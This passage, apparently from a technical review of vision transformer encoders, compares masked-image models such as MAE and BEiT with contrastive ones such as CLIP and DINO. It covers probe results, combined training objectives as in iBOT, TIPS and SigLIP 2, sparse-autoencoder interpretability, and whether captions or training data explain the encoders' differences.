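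Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues (2023), in *Objectives Matter*, also used CKA but called MAE very dissimilar to both MoCo and DINO. Both papers used the same size of transformer, so the disagreement probably comes from which parts of the network they compared. *Objectives Matter* compared the components inside every layer and found the largest differences in the outputs of attention and layer normalisation, and smaller ones in the MLPs. Similar layers also sat at different depths, with the first quarter of MAE resembling the first half of MoCo. Neither paper sets a cut-off for what counts as similar. Both agree that the training objective matters, and *Objectives Matter* found that two contrastive-style models with different architectures were more alike than a contrastive transformer and a masked one.

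None of this shows whether two encoders share features. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, point out that two representations can be similar overall but contain different features, or share features without being similar overall.

How the models differ in practice depends heavily on the task. The table gives each Base model's best result from any layer, with the layer (out of 12) in brackets. The ImageNet test compares class tokens and labels each picture from its 20 nearest training pictures. The other two columns use patch tokens. None of the tasks involves training the encoder further.

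| Encoder | ImageNet, nearest neighbours (%) | Following objects through a video (0 to 1) | Finding the same point on two objects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 83.8 (12) | 0.59 (8) | 28.6 (9) |
| CLIP | 75.8 (12) | 0.60 (9) | 30.7 (8) |
| DINO | 76.1 (12) | 0.60 (12) | 28.3 (9) |
| MoCo v3 | 71.6 (12) | 0.61 (11) | 25.9 (9) |
| MAE | 45.2 (12) | 0.54 (12) | 22.7 (11) |
| BEiT | 26.8 (8) | 0.58 (9) | 24.1 (8) |
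| Random vectors | 0.1 | 0.06 | 1.3 |

The masked models are far behind at naming the main object and much closer on the other tasks. Part of the gap in naming comes from using the class token, which neither MAE's loss nor BEiT's acts on directly, so MAE's 45% is surprisingly high. CLIP does best at matching points between objects, such as the same ear on two cats, but with features from layer 8 rather than its final output. The original CLIP therefore already showed what Bolya and colleagues later found, that a contrastive encoder's good spatial features are in its middle layers.

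Walmer and colleagues also clustered patch tokens and checked whether each cluster corresponded to one kind of thing. For whole objects, CLIP and the supervised model had by far the purest clusters, and MAE and BEiT had much less pure ones. For parts of objects, such as heads and wheels, the gap narrowed, and DINO and MoCo overtook CLIP. BEiT Large was about as good as the best models at parts, unlike BEiT Base, while larger MAE models did worse than MAE Base.

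These comparisons date from 2022 and 2023 and use masked models trained only on ImageNet. DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, two of the reference encoders of 2026, combine masked prediction with losses on the whole image. A comparison of MoCo and SimMIM can help isolate the effect of a loss, but it doesn't describe the encoders researchers now use most.

### Why a linear probe finds so little in MAE

MAE does much better after fine-tuning than with a linear probe, and design choices affect the probe's accuracy much more than fine-tuned accuracy. In He and colleagues' experiments with a Large model, the probe's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 73.5% depending on the share of patches hidden. Fine-tuned accuracy was similar for any share between 40% and 80%. Training without random crops lowered the probe's accuracy to 65.7%, but it lowered fine-tuned accuracy by less than a point, to 84.0%.

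Fine-tuned accuracy is also an imperfect measure of what pretraining taught the encoder, because most of that accuracy comes from training on the labels. He and colleagues reached 82.5% by training the same network on the labels from scratch, and pretraining with MAE added only 2.4 points. Two quite different encoders can therefore end up with almost the same score.

Shekhar and colleagues used Base models to look for the information that the probe misses. They first replaced the linear probe on MAE's final class token with deeper classifiers. MAE gained 1.33 points with a three-layer classifier, while MoCo and DINO gained less than half a point from deeper classifiers. So MAE's final layer contains some information about the class that a linear classifier can't use.

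More of it was in other layers. The table shows the accuracy of linear probes on class tokens from one or more layers.

| Encoder | Final layer (%) | Final layer and best other layer (%) | All layers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 77.8 | 78.0 | 77.2 |
| MoCo v3 | 76.3 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| MAE | 67.7 | 69.5 | 70.1 |

A probe on two layers has twice as many inputs, which alone might raise its accuracy. Shekhar and colleagues tested this by giving the probe two copies of the final layer, and found that the extra inputs didn't explain the gain. MAE spreads information about the class across its layers, whereas MoCo and DINO concentrate nearly all of it in the final class token. But even a probe on every MAE layer scores about six points below one on MoCo's final layer alone, so this spread explains only part of the gap.

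Park and colleagues found that a linear probe did better on SimMIM than on MoCo in the early layers and worse in the late ones, where SimMIM's accuracy fell. SimMIM has only one linear layer to turn tokens into colours, so its last transformer layers have to act as a decoder. BEiT has no separate decoder either, and its nearest-neighbour accuracy peaks at layer 8. MAE's separate decoder avoids this at Base size, but apparently not at larger sizes. Walmer and colleagues found that the late layers of the Large and Huge versions were more similar to the early layers than to the middle ones, as if the encoder were returning to local detail.

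MAE also gets low probe scores because it keeps distinctions that don't matter for naming an object. Shekhar and colleagues trained an image generator to reconstruct a picture from an encoder's output alone. They generated several versions from each output and took the features that stayed constant to be the ones it encoded. With MoCo or DINO, an animal facing left in the original sometimes faced right in the generated versions, but with MAE it always faced the same way. MoCo's training matches a photograph with its mirror image, so the encoder can discard the direction, whereas MAE needs it to put the hidden pixels on the correct side. A linear probe on MAE therefore has to recognise dogs from vectors that differ depending on which way the dog faces.

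The same information can help when position matters. Shekhar and colleagues froze the encoders and trained object detectors on them. On COCO, average precision was 30.3 for MAE and 28.8 for MoCo. MAE's advantage came from small objects (18.7 against 15.5), and it was slightly worse on large ones. DINO beat MAE when trained as usual, but scored slightly lower (30.0) when trained without its usual small crops. So an encoder with a low ImageNet probe score can still contain features that are useful without fine-tuning.

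Choices about masking also affect the gap. Gui and colleagues masked patches that attracted more attention and contained more low-frequency content, rather than random ones, and dropped some others altogether. This raised MAE's linear probe accuracy by 1.3 to 3.9 points on four datasets. The original MAE's low scores are therefore partly due to its masking method.

### What fine-tuning reorganises

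Fine-tuning MAE on ImageNet labels makes it resemble a contrastive model. Shekhar and colleagues found that the fine-tuned MAE was highly similar, as measured by CKA, to a MoCo model that had never seen labels. Attention and layer normalisation, which had differed most before fine-tuning, became the most similar, while the MLPs in late layers became less similar. Probing additional layers no longer helped, because class information was now available in the final class token. Images generated from that token no longer preserved the direction an animal faced.

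Park and colleagues saw a related change in SimMIM, whose late attention maps depended much less on the query after fine-tuning. The early layers seem to keep more of what they learned in pretraining. When the researchers reset a few early layers to random weights before fine-tuning, SimMIM lost more accuracy than MoCo. Resetting late layers generally hurt SimMIM less than MoCo. However, they ran this experiment only once and used the same fine-tuning settings for both models.

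This limits what researchers can learn about masked training from a fine-tuned model. If a fine-tuned MAE contains a feature for beagles, the feature may come from the ImageNet labels, which include beagles, rather than from masked training. To attribute a feature to masked prediction, researchers have to find it in the encoder before fine-tuning.

### Are MAE's features less interpretable?

Park, Walmer, Shekhar and their colleagues measured whole layers and attention heads. They didn't examine what single neurons or sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in MAE respond to. Their results therefore don't show that MAE's features are harder to understand than CLIP's, although MAE's low probe scores and blurred reconstructions can give that impression.

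Some of MAE's heads do have a role that people can describe. Walmer and colleagues found that every model they examined has heads that attend to a point at a fixed offset from the current patch, such as the patch directly to its left. Such a head lets a transformer check whether one thing lies to the left of another, which attention spread evenly around a patch can't do. In CLIP, DINO and MoCo, these heads typically occur only in the first three to six layers, whereas MAE and BEiT also have them deeper in the network. Walmer and colleagues believe that vision transformers need such heads, but they didn't test this by removing any.

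All six models also had heads whose attention picked out the main object by about layer 6, and MAE's best heads matched the object's outline about as well as DINO's. The team chose the best head in each layer by comparing the heads' attention with outlines drawn by people, so the result shows that MAE separates objects from their backgrounds, but not how it uses that separation.

SAE research has concentrated on encoders other than MAE, SimMIM and BEiT. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trains SAEs on patch tokens and gives CLIP and DINOv2 as example encoders, and *From What to How* (2025) uses SAEs to study CLIP's components. The SAE experiments by Pach et al., Joseph et al. and Zaigrajew et al., and those in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, don't include any of the three masked models, so they can't support a claim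 that masked models have less interpretable features.

A probe score can't answer this question either, because an SAE feature may respond consistently to a vertical edge on the left of the frame and still be useless for telling a beagle from a corgi. The offset heads and the texture results make it plausible that MAE has many such features, but they don't show how many.

DINOv2's training includes masked prediction, and its hand-labelled SAE features were broadly similar to CLIP's, so masked prediction is compatible with features that people can recognise. This is indirect evidence about masked image modelling, because DINOv2 predicts a teacher network's output for the hidden patches, not their pixels, and is also trained with a loss on the whole image.

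For a direct comparison, researchers could train SAEs of the same size on MAE and MoCo v3, which share an architecture and training pictures, and have people rate the features without knowing which model they came from. Järve and colleagues' method could then help show which features the models share. For each feature in one SAE, it finds the feature in another whose activations rank the same pictures most similarly. Järve and colleagues applied it to different layers and training stages of a single transformer, but it only requires both SAEs to process the same pictures. They used class tokens, though, and a fair test of MAE would have to include patch tokens, because MAE's loss depends on what those tokens contain.

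## What happens when masked prediction and contrastive training are combined?

CLIP's loss applies to the whole image, while a masked loss applies to individual patches, so researchers can train one encoder on both. Adding a masked loss to an otherwise unchanged CLIP training setup also gives better evidence of what that loss contributes than comparing CLIP with MAE, because CLIP and MAE differ in many other ways.

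### What the network predicts

Masked methods that hide the same patches can still teach different things, because they differ in the target, which is what the network predicts for each hidden patch. If the patch is part of a lawn, MAE has to predict its colour values, including as much of the pattern of grass blades as the context reveals. BEiT predicts a code that drops some of this detail, but the codes still mostly describe colour and texture because the network that assigns them learned them by reconstructing pixels.

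iBOT, from 2021, predicts the network's own vectors. Like DINO, it has a teacher and a student, but here the teacher processes the full picture and the student a version with patches hidden. A small extra network, the head, turns each patch's vector into probabilities over a set of learned categories called prototypes. The loss is

L = −Σᵢ mᵢ (qᵢ · log pᵢ)

where qᵢ holds the teacher's probabilities for patch i, pᵢ holds the student's, and mᵢ is 1 for a hidden patch and 0 for a visible one. With two prototypes and teacher probabilities of (0.9, 0.1), a student that matches them has a loss of 0.33, and one that answers (0.5, 0.5) has a loss of 0.69.

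The student only has to predict distinctions that the teacher makes. For example, the context may show that a masked patch contains fine stripes without showing which side of a stripe is dark. A pixel loss then favours grey, the average of the two possibilities. If the teacher gives both the same vector, representing roughly "fine stripes", the student can match it exactly.

The teacher and student could give every patch the same vector, which would bring the loss to zero without the student learning anything. Updating the teacher slowly helps to prevent this. iBOT also includes DINO's loss on the class token, and DINOv2 uses both losses.

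I-JEPA, from 2023, predicts a teacher's vectors too, but it compares vectors directly, without prototypes. It has no separate loss on the whole picture.

EVA (2022) takes its targets from an already trained CLIP image encoder. EVA's masked training uses no captions, but the CLIP encoder used captions to learn which differences matter. Finding a beagle feature in EVA would therefore be weak evidence that masked prediction alone produces such features.

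*TIPS* (Maninis, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares frozen encoders on two tasks. When a linear classifier labelled the pixels of PASCAL photographs, its overlap with the correct labels was 82.3% for iBOT's Large model, 67.6% for MAE's Huge model and 66.4% for DINO's Base model. On naming the main object of an ImageNet picture from its nearest neighbours, DINO came first at 77.4%, followed by iBOT at 72.9% and MAE at 49.4%. Predicting vectors, as iBOT does, seems to give patch tokens that are easier to use than predicting pixels, as MAE does, but these models also differ in size and in other parts of their training.

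### Pixels or vectors alongside CLIP's loss

Dong, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *MaskCLIP* (unrelated to the segmentation method of the same name), kept more of the setup fixed. They trained ViT-B/16 models for 25 epochs on the same 15 million captioned photographs, with CLIP's loss either alone or combined with SimCLR's image-only contrastive loss, MAE's pixel prediction, or MaskCLIP's own objective. MaskCLIP predicts a teacher's vectors for hidden patches, as iBOT does, but like MAE it removes 75% of the patches before the encoder and fills the gaps in a small decoder.

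| Training | ImageNet, zero-shot (%) | ImageNet, linear probe (%) | ImageNet, fine-tuned (%) | ADE20K, zero-shot segmentation (overlap, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 37.6 | 66.5 | 82.3 | 7.2 |
| CLIP + SimCLR | 42.8 | 72.1 | 82.6 | 6.3 |
| CLIP + MAE | 42.1 | 68.5 | 83.2 | 8.3 |
| MaskCLIP | 44.5 | 73.7 | 83.6 | 10.2 |

The last column gives segmentation scores obtained without segmentation training, by comparing each patch with the text embeddings of the class names. SimCLR's loss, which applies to the whole image, improved the linear probe score by 5.6 points but made segmentation slightly worse. Predicting pixels slightly improved segmentation but raised the probe score by only 2.0 points. Predicting vectors improved both more than predicting pixels did, although all the segmentation scores are low.

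MaskCLIP also hides words in the captions and trains the text encoder to fill them in, which accounts for part of its lead. Without this text loss, zero-shot accuracy was 42.8%, only 0.7 points above CLIP + MAE, but fine-tuned accuracy stayed at 83.6%. With the text loss but no masked image loss, zero-shot accuracy was 42.0% and fine-tuned accuracy was 82.4%. So much of the zero-shot gain comes from a better text encoder, while the gain after fine-tuning comes mainly from masked image prediction. The large gap on the linear probe is probably due to the change of target, since the text loss doesn't act on the image encoder directly, but the ablation doesn't include that probe.

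The two objectives can also interfere with each other. Dong and colleagues weighted the masked image loss at 0.05 and CLIP's loss at 1. When they raised the masked image loss's weight to 1, zero-shot accuracy fell to 38.5% and linear-probe accuracy to 68.2%.

They also tried a two-stage method similar to EVA's, first training CLIP and then using its features as targets for masked prediction. This raised CLIP's fine-tuned scores from 82.3% to 83.4% on ImageNet classification and from 47.8% to 48.2% on ADE20K segmentation. MAE alone, trained on the same photographs, reached 82.5% and 46.5%. CLIP's features were therefore better targets than pixels, though the two-stage method also took longer to train. MaskCLIP, which learns both tasks at once, did better on segmentation, at 50.5%.

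### Adding one loss at a time

Maninis and colleagues added two losses to CLIP in turn, using a Base-sized model and 116 million picture–caption pairs. The first was DINO-style self-distillation on the class token, and the second was masked prediction of the teacher's patch vectors.

| Training | Segmentation, PASCAL (overlap, %) | Depth error, NYUv2 | ImageNet, nearest neighbours (%) | Flickr30k, right caption first (%) |
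|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 64.4 | 0.620 | 76.9 | 79.1 |
| + self-distillation | 70.3 | 0.589 | 79.1 | 81.5 |
| + masked prediction | 75.9 | 0.511 | 79.0 | 82.6 |

Self-distillation improved every score. Adding masked prediction then greatly improved scores on the two tasks that use patch tokens and changed the others by about a point or less. Because the team added masked prediction second, the table doesn't show what it would do without self-distillation.

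Better captions had a similar effect on segmentation. When Maninis and colleagues replaced the web captions with ones written by a captioning model, CLIP reached 74.5% without any added loss. The content of the captions can therefore improve patch tokens, as can a loss on the patches. CLIP's nearest-neighbour accuracy fell to 70.0%, however, perhaps because the new captions mention a "black SUV" where the web text gives the exact model of car.

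### Why a masked loss can leave patches poorly matched to text

In iBOT's loss, mᵢ is zero for every visible patch, so the student's output for those patches can be almost anything, as long as the network can still predict the hidden ones. In *TIPSv2*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the student's outputs for visible patches stayed poorly matched to the teacher's during training. They then removed mᵢ so that the loss covers every patch, and called the result iBOT++.

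Adding iBOT to a Large CLIP model raised the overlap of a linear segmentation probe on ADE20K from 35.7% to 41.3%, and adding iBOT++ raised it to 42.8%. The difference between the two losses was much larger when patches were matched to class names without training a probe. On PASCAL Context, CLIP scored 4.3%, CLIP with iBOT 8.0% and CLIP with iBOT++ 22.9%. In a larger model with two class tokens, iBOT lowered this score from 18.2% to 16.4%, while iBOT++ raised it to 28.2%. A masked loss can thus make local information easier for a trained probe to read without bringing patches much closer to the names of their classes.

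Hiding patches is still necessary. Cao and colleagues' model scored 13.6% at matching patches to class names on ADE20K when they hid 75% of the patches, but only 1.0% when they hid none and applied the loss to every patch. With nothing hidden, the student only has to match the output of a slightly older version of itself on the same input, so it probably learns little.

When the teacher was already trained and frozen, however, the student did best without masking. It scored 31.4% on PASCAL Context without the background class, compared with 6.9% for the teacher. A student initialised with the teacher's weights scored 6.4%. Cao and colleagues infer that the student has to be trained from scratch to avoid the teacher's arrangement, but they don't identify how the two arrangements differ. Their test also uses the value vectors of the last attention layer, whereas the loss is applied to the final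 patch tokens, so some of the change may be in where the network stores the information.

Contrastive training in turn helps masked prediction by keeping the encoder from collapsing to a constant vector, since CLIP's loss requires different embeddings for different pictures. Cao and colleagues could therefore drop the slow copy of the encoder and keep only a slow copy of the head, with little change in the scores. Training became unstable when they dropped the slow copy of the head as well.

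### SigLIP 2's recipe

SigLIP 2 combines more objectives than any of these models, and Tschannen and colleagues introduced them in stages to save computation.

| Stage | Losses |
|---|---|
| First 80% of training | Sigmoid loss and decoder loss, equally weighted |
| Last 20% | The same, plus self-distillation and masked prediction |
| Extra training for the two Base models | Sigmoid loss only, on 4 billion selected examples |

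The decoder is a text transformer that reads the image encoder's unpooled patch tokens. It learns to write the caption, to predict a region's coordinates from its description, and to describe a region from its coordinates. Google doesn't release the decoder with the model, so it matters only through its effect on the encoder.

At the 80% mark, training adds a teacher that starts as a copy of the student. Self-distillation uses eight partial views of each picture, and masked prediction hides half of the patches. The sigmoid and decoder losses still use the original picture, so the altered views don't interfere with matching it to its caption. The masked loss has a final weight of 0.25 in the 400-million-parameter model and about 0.06 in the Base models. The Base models then train on the sigmoid loss alone, which might undo some of the masked loss's effect.

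The gains over SigLIP are clearest on tasks that use patch tokens. The table compares 400-million-parameter models with frozen encoders on 384 × 384-pixel images.

| Test | SigLIP | SigLIP 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, PASCAL (overlap, %) | 73.8 | 78.1 |
| Segmentation, ADE20K (overlap, %) | 40.8 | 45.4 |
| Depth error, NYUv2 | 0.563 | 0.466 |
| Surface direction error, NYUv2 (degrees) | 24.1 | 23.0 |

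After fine-tuning for object detection, the difference was smaller. Average precision on COCO rose from 44.3 to 45.2.

Tschannen and colleagues don't report an ablation that removes one loss at a time, so the cause of these gains isn't established. Masked prediction probably contributed to the segmentation and depth results, judging by the ablation in *TIPS*, the paper SigLIP 2's masked loss comes from. But that experiment used CLIP's softmax loss and didn't wait until the last fifth of training to add the extra losses, as SigLIP 2 did.

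SigLIP 2 is better than SigLIP at finding an object from a description, and the evidence suggests that the decoder is the reason. On RefCOCO, which tests this skill, the Large SigLIP model located 67.3% of objects and SigLIP 2 located 86.0%. LocCa, an earlier model trained with the same decoder loss but without the sigmoid or masked losses, located 88.3%.

One variant of SigLIP 2, NaFlex, skips self-distillation and masked prediction, the two losses that the standard model adds late in training. At 400 million parameters and 256 patches, NaFlex scored 83.5% on ImageNet without labelled examples, compared with 83.4% for the standard model. The two losses therefore seem unnecessary for naming the main object, but NaFlex also had a longer final training phase and kept pictures close to their original proportions, which may also have affected its score. Comparing the two models on segmentation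 would show more about the effect of masked prediction.

Comparisons with SigLIP 2 can't isolate the effect of the sigmoid loss either. SigLIP uses the same loss, while CLIP uses a different one but also differs in the decoder, the two losses added late in training, the pooling, the training images and the text tokenization. A controlled test would train SigLIP 2's full recipe twice, once with the sigmoid loss and once with CLIP's softmax loss.

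The theoretical analysis of the sigmoid loss by Bangachev and colleagues doesn't fill the gap, because it covers only the final embeddings of pictures and texts. The other losses could shape the patch tokens in many ways without changing its results.

### What researchers have seen inside the mixtures

Most of this evidence consists of benchmark scores, which measure what a classifier or a text embedding can get out of the tokens. Park and colleagues looked at the layers of a simpler mixture, trained without captions. They took a weighted sum of SimMIM's masked loss and the image-only contrastive loss of MoCo v3:

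L = (1 − λ) L_masked + λ L_contrastive

On ImageNet, some mixtures beat both pure methods with a linear probe and after fine-tuning. With λ = 0.2, the mixture reached 68.8% on iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal species, compared with 62.1% for SimMIM and 66.2% for MoCo. On ADE20K segmentation it scored 42.2%, 2.5 points above MoCo, the better of the two pure methods. If the encoder were only a compromise between the two methods, we would expect its scores to fall between theirs.

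The attention maps suggest how the mixture avoids the compromise. In its early layers, where a token attends depends on which token it is, as in SimMIM. In its last layers, all the tokens attend to much the same places, as in MoCo. The early layers also strengthen abrupt changes across the grid of tokens, and the late layers weaken them. So the two objectives seem to shape different layers. Park and colleagues made these measurements for only one value of λ. The measurements also describe whole layers, so the mixture's individual features could still differ from those of both SimMIM and MoCo.

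Most published analyses of the internals of combined models trained with captions are visualisations. Dong and colleagues mapped how well each part of a photograph of white teddy bears in snow matched the phrase for the bears. CLIP + MAE confused the bears with the snow, apparently because both are white, while MaskCLIP separated them. Cao and colleagues coloured image patches according to the main directions in which the patch tokens vary. Their model's maps were smoother and had clearer object outlines than SigLIP 2's. Both comparisons use selected examples, and neither identifies a feature or tests its effect on the model's output.

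Researchers have used sparse autoencoders to find local and global features in SigLIP 2, but studying only the finished model can't show which loss produced them. Because SigLIP 2 is trained in stages, researchers could continue training from the 80% mark with and without the masked loss, fit the same kind of autoencoder to both encoders, and check which features appear only with the masked loss.

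## Do the differences come from language supervision or from the data?

When CLIP has a feature that an image-only encoder lacks, the feature may come from the captions or from the training images. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, argue that it comes from the captions. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 24,576 features on patch tokens from layer 11 of CLIP and DINOv2 (both Base size) and looked at the images that most activate each feature.

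One CLIP feature responds to the Rio de Janeiro cityscape, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another responds to crashed cars and planes, in cartoons as well as photographs. To find the nearest DINOv2 features, the team marked the relevant patches in the same pictures, summed the SAE activations over those patches and took the most active features. The nearest match to the Brazil feature responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activate it most show lamps. The nearest match to the accident feature did not respond to some of the accidents.

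These examples are hand-picked, and Stevens and colleagues don't count how many features in CLIP or DINOv2 stay consistent across image styles. DINOv2 might also represent Brazil with several features together, which a search for one matching feature would miss. The paper's causal tests used other features. Suppressing "blue feathers" in CLIP changed a classifier's answer from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue, and suppressing "sand" in DINOv2 changed the output for a beach to ground and water. Both encoders therefore have features whose effects on the output match their labels.

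Image-only training can also produce features for broad categories. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) scored SAE features from all layers of DINOv2 by how well they cover a category that contains several narrower ones. Of 491,520 features, 479 scored above 0.99, compared with 6 of the same number of random vectors and none of the model's 61,440 original units. Such features are still rare, at about one in a thousand, and the objects in a broad category may look more alike than the images that fit "Brazil" do.

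CLIP and DINOv2 were trained on different pictures, which is the biggest problem with this comparison. OpenAI's search terms for CLIP included Wikipedia names, which probably brought in many photographs of famous places. DINOv2's curated set may contain far fewer pictures of Copacabana, for example. The comparison of feature circuits in CLIP, DINOv2 and a supervised model has the same weakness.

### The same ten million pictures

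Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, removed this difference by training their own CLIP and DINO encoders. Both are ViT-B/16 models trained for 20 epochs, with the same optimiser and learning rate, on 10 million captioned web images from the public DataComp collection. Only CLIP received the captions. The table gives linear-probe accuracy, in percent, for these matched encoders and for the released ones.

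| Test | CLIP, released | DINO, released | CLIP, matched | DINO, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.5 | 76.1 | 65.8 | 66.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures, 10 classes) | 93.4 | 93.5 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| Stanford Cars | 80.8 | 61.2 | 74.7 | 54.1 |
| CUB (bird species) | 74.9 | 71.0 | 52.3 | 43.0 |
| Flowers | 89.7 | 83.2 | 78.7 | 80.7 |

CLIP's small lead over DINO on ImageNet disappears when both are trained on the same pictures. Its lead in recognising car models is 19.6 points for the released encoders and 20.6 for those trained on the same pictures, so the choice of pictures is unlikely to explain it. Its lead on birds grows from 3.9 to 9.3 points, perhaps because the released DINO was trained on ImageNet, which contains many bird photographs.

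Liu and colleagues conclude that language supervision helps an encoder distinguish similar categories. On flowers, however, CLIP's 6.5-point lead turns into a 2-point deficit. The benefit seems to depend on the kind of category and can't be inferred from how similar the classes look.

The experiment trains both encoders on the same pictures, but CLIP also gets extra data from the captions, which often name the thing in the picture. The losses differ too, since DINO's doesn't push different photographs apart. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of adding captions and changing the loss. Training an image-only contrastive encoder, such as MoCo, on the same pictures would help to separate the two effects.

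Counting repeats, each matched encoder processed about 200 million images during training. The original CLIP processed 12.8 billion, or 64 times as many, and the original DINO processed 384 million. Liu and colleagues name the small scale of their experiment as its main limitation.

### Which pictures count as similar?

To see how captions change the embedding space, Liu and colleagues collected pairs of training pictures with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in one encoder and below 0.5 in the other. Pairs that were similar only in CLIP tended to show the same kind of object, or contain the same written words, in different styles, while pairs that were similar only in DINO tended to share colours or a visual style. This resembles the contrast that Stevens and colleagues drew between the "accident" feature and its nearest match in DINOv2, but Liu and colleagues' two encoders were trained on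 the same pictures.

The displayed pairs are again selected examples, so the team added two small tests. In the first, each picture contained a different letter or number. The average similarity between pictures was 0.877 in DINO and 0.713 in CLIP, so CLIP separates the characters better. In the second, the pictures contained simple patterns such as grids and dots. Average similarity was 0.478 in DINO and 0.497 in CLIP, which the team takes as evidence that DINO is more sensitive to visual structure.

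The second difference is too small to be strong evidence, especially without a measure of how much the result varies between sets of patterns. Raw cosines are also hard to compare across encoders. If one encoder's embeddings lie in a narrower cone, its cosines are higher, and a fixed threshold of 0.8 selects less unusual pairs. Comparing the two tests within each encoder partly avoids this problem. Characters are more similar to each other than patterns are, by 0.40 in DINO but only 0.22 in CLIP. This supports the claim about characters, though telling an A from a B requires only sensitivity to letter shapes, not word meanings.

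### Questions about pictures, and the sigmoid swap

Liu and colleagues then put each encoder into LLaVA-1.5 and trained the rest of the system the same way each time. They tested each system on multiple-choice questions from 20 datasets, first with the language model Vicuna-7B and then with Qwen2-7B. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Questions | CLIP, Vicuna | DINO, Vicuna | CLIP, Qwen2 | DINO, Qwen2 |
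|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 46.2 | 46.2 | 57.9 | 54.0 |
| Reasoning | 41.2 | 41.5 | 47.7 | 47.6 |
| Documents and charts | 33.2 | 33.1 | 40.6 | 39.9 |
| Reading text | 47.5 | 40.0 | 51.4 | 47.6 |
| Average | 41.4 | 40.7 | 49.7 | 47.7 |

With Vicuna as the language model, the only clear difference is in reading text, where CLIP leads by 7.5 points. With Qwen2, that lead halves to 3.8 points, but CLIP also leads by 3.9 points on general questions. The encoders are the same in both cases, so the size of the advantage depends on how well the language model can use their vectors. Oddly, CLIP has no real lead on documents and charts, which contain a lot of text. Both encoders score low there, so those questions may be too hard for either.

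Liu and colleagues used the same setup to compare the two language-image losses. When they replaced CLIP's softmax loss with SigLIP's sigmoid loss and changed nothing else, the average score with Vicuna fell from 41.4% to 40.8%. Replacing CLIP's text encoder with a frozen, pretrained Vicuna gave 40.5%. Neither change raised the average, and they infer that the exact form of language supervision matters little.

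That seems right for question answering at this scale, but the average can hide a large change in one ability. Removing the captions altogether lowered the average by only 0.7 points, about as much as swapping the loss, even though it lowered the score for reading text by 7.5 points. The sigmoid loss could have had a similarly uneven effect. The test also doesn't examine features, so it can't show whether the sigmoid loss arranges them differently. Still, it gives no reason to attribute the large differences between the released CLIP and SigLIP models to the loss.

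### Two billion pictures

In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) ran a matched comparison with 200 times as many pictures. They trained CLIP on 2 billion captioned pictures from MetaCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP's data, and trained image-only models on the same pictures without the captions. Their main image-only model, Web-DINO, follows the DINOv2 recipe. Both kinds of encoder had between 1 and 7 billion parameters. The team froze each encoder, connected it to the language model Llama-3 8B and averaged the results on 16 question-answering benchmarks.

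CLIP's scores largely stopped improving beyond 3 billion parameters, while Web-DINO's kept rising. With 5 billion or more parameters, Web-DINO could exceed CLIP's average score. Its largest version also matched CLIP on charts and written text after training on 8 billion images, counting repeats.

An image-only encoder can therefore match CLIP on these questions, but it may need to be much larger. The 7-billion-parameter Web-DINO averaged 55.2% at the standard resolution. A SigLIP encoder with 400 million parameters averaged 55.4%, although SigLIP had processed more than five times as many images.

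The choice of training pictures also had a large effect. When Fan and colleagues trained DINO models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on ImageNet instead of web pictures, the models scored lower on every measure and didn't improve with size. They suspected that web pictures help with reading because many of them contain writing. To test this, they filtered the training set in two ways and trained 2-billion-parameter encoders, each on 2 billion pictures including repeats. The scores are percentages.

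| Encoder | Training pictures | All questions | General questions | Charts and written text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | All | 53.0 | 72.2 | 36.1 |
| Web-DINO | All | 50.8 | 72.8 | 26.8 |
| Web-DINO | The 50.3% that contain text | 53.4 | 73.0 | 33.2 |
| Web-DINO | The 1.3% with charts, tables or documents | 53.7 | 70.7 | 40.4 |

On the full set, CLIP leads Web-DINO by 9.3 points on charts and written text. Web-DINO leads by 4.3 points when trained on the smallest set, in which each picture comes up about 77 times. An image-only loss can evidently produce an encoder that supports reading if enough of the pictures contain text.

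However, the filtered models were no longer trained on the same pictures as CLIP. CLIP might also have improved if trained on the filtered sets, but the team didn't report such a model. The gain came mostly from charts and documents. On ChartQA, a test about charts, Web-DINO's accuracy rose from 23.3% to 47.5%, well above CLIP's 32.8%. On OCRBench, which tests reading more broadly, it rose from 15.6% to 29.4%, still below CLIP's 32.9%.

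Fan and colleagues also measured how closely an image encoder's groupings match those of a language model trained only on text. Using pictures and captions from Wikipedia, they checked whether pictures that are neighbours in the encoder have captions that are neighbours in Llama-3.1. The match was closer for Web-DINO than for the original DINOv2. It improved slightly with model size and most with the number of training pictures processed. So image-only encoders seem to become more like language models in how they group things. Koepke and colleagues later found that the match weakens on larger test sets and mostly reflects coarse categories.

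None of these measurements concerns individual features. The language model was fine-tuned on top of each encoder, so two encoders could reach the same score with different features.

### Word meanings without captions

Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026) present a stronger challenge to Stevens and colleagues in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, published in October. They asked whether an encoder trained without captions places images of written words close together when the words are related in meaning, such as "germany" and "berlin".

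They drew each word on the same 96 photographs, using varied fonts, sizes, colours and positions. Each word picture had a control, in which a scrambled patch of texture replaced the letters in the same place. If f is the encoder, the raw vector for a word w is

r(w) = (1/96) Σₛ [ f(photograph s with w) − f(photograph s with scrambled w) ]

and the word direction is r(w) minus the average of r over the whole vocabulary. The first subtraction removes most of what comes from the photograph and from having something printed on it. The second removes what all words have in common. Suppose two words have the raw vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine is 0.98, so they look nearly identical. If the average over the vocabulary is (10, 0), the directions are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exactly opposite. This common part made up 93% of the average squared length in the largest DINOv2 model, but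 only 27% in CLIP.

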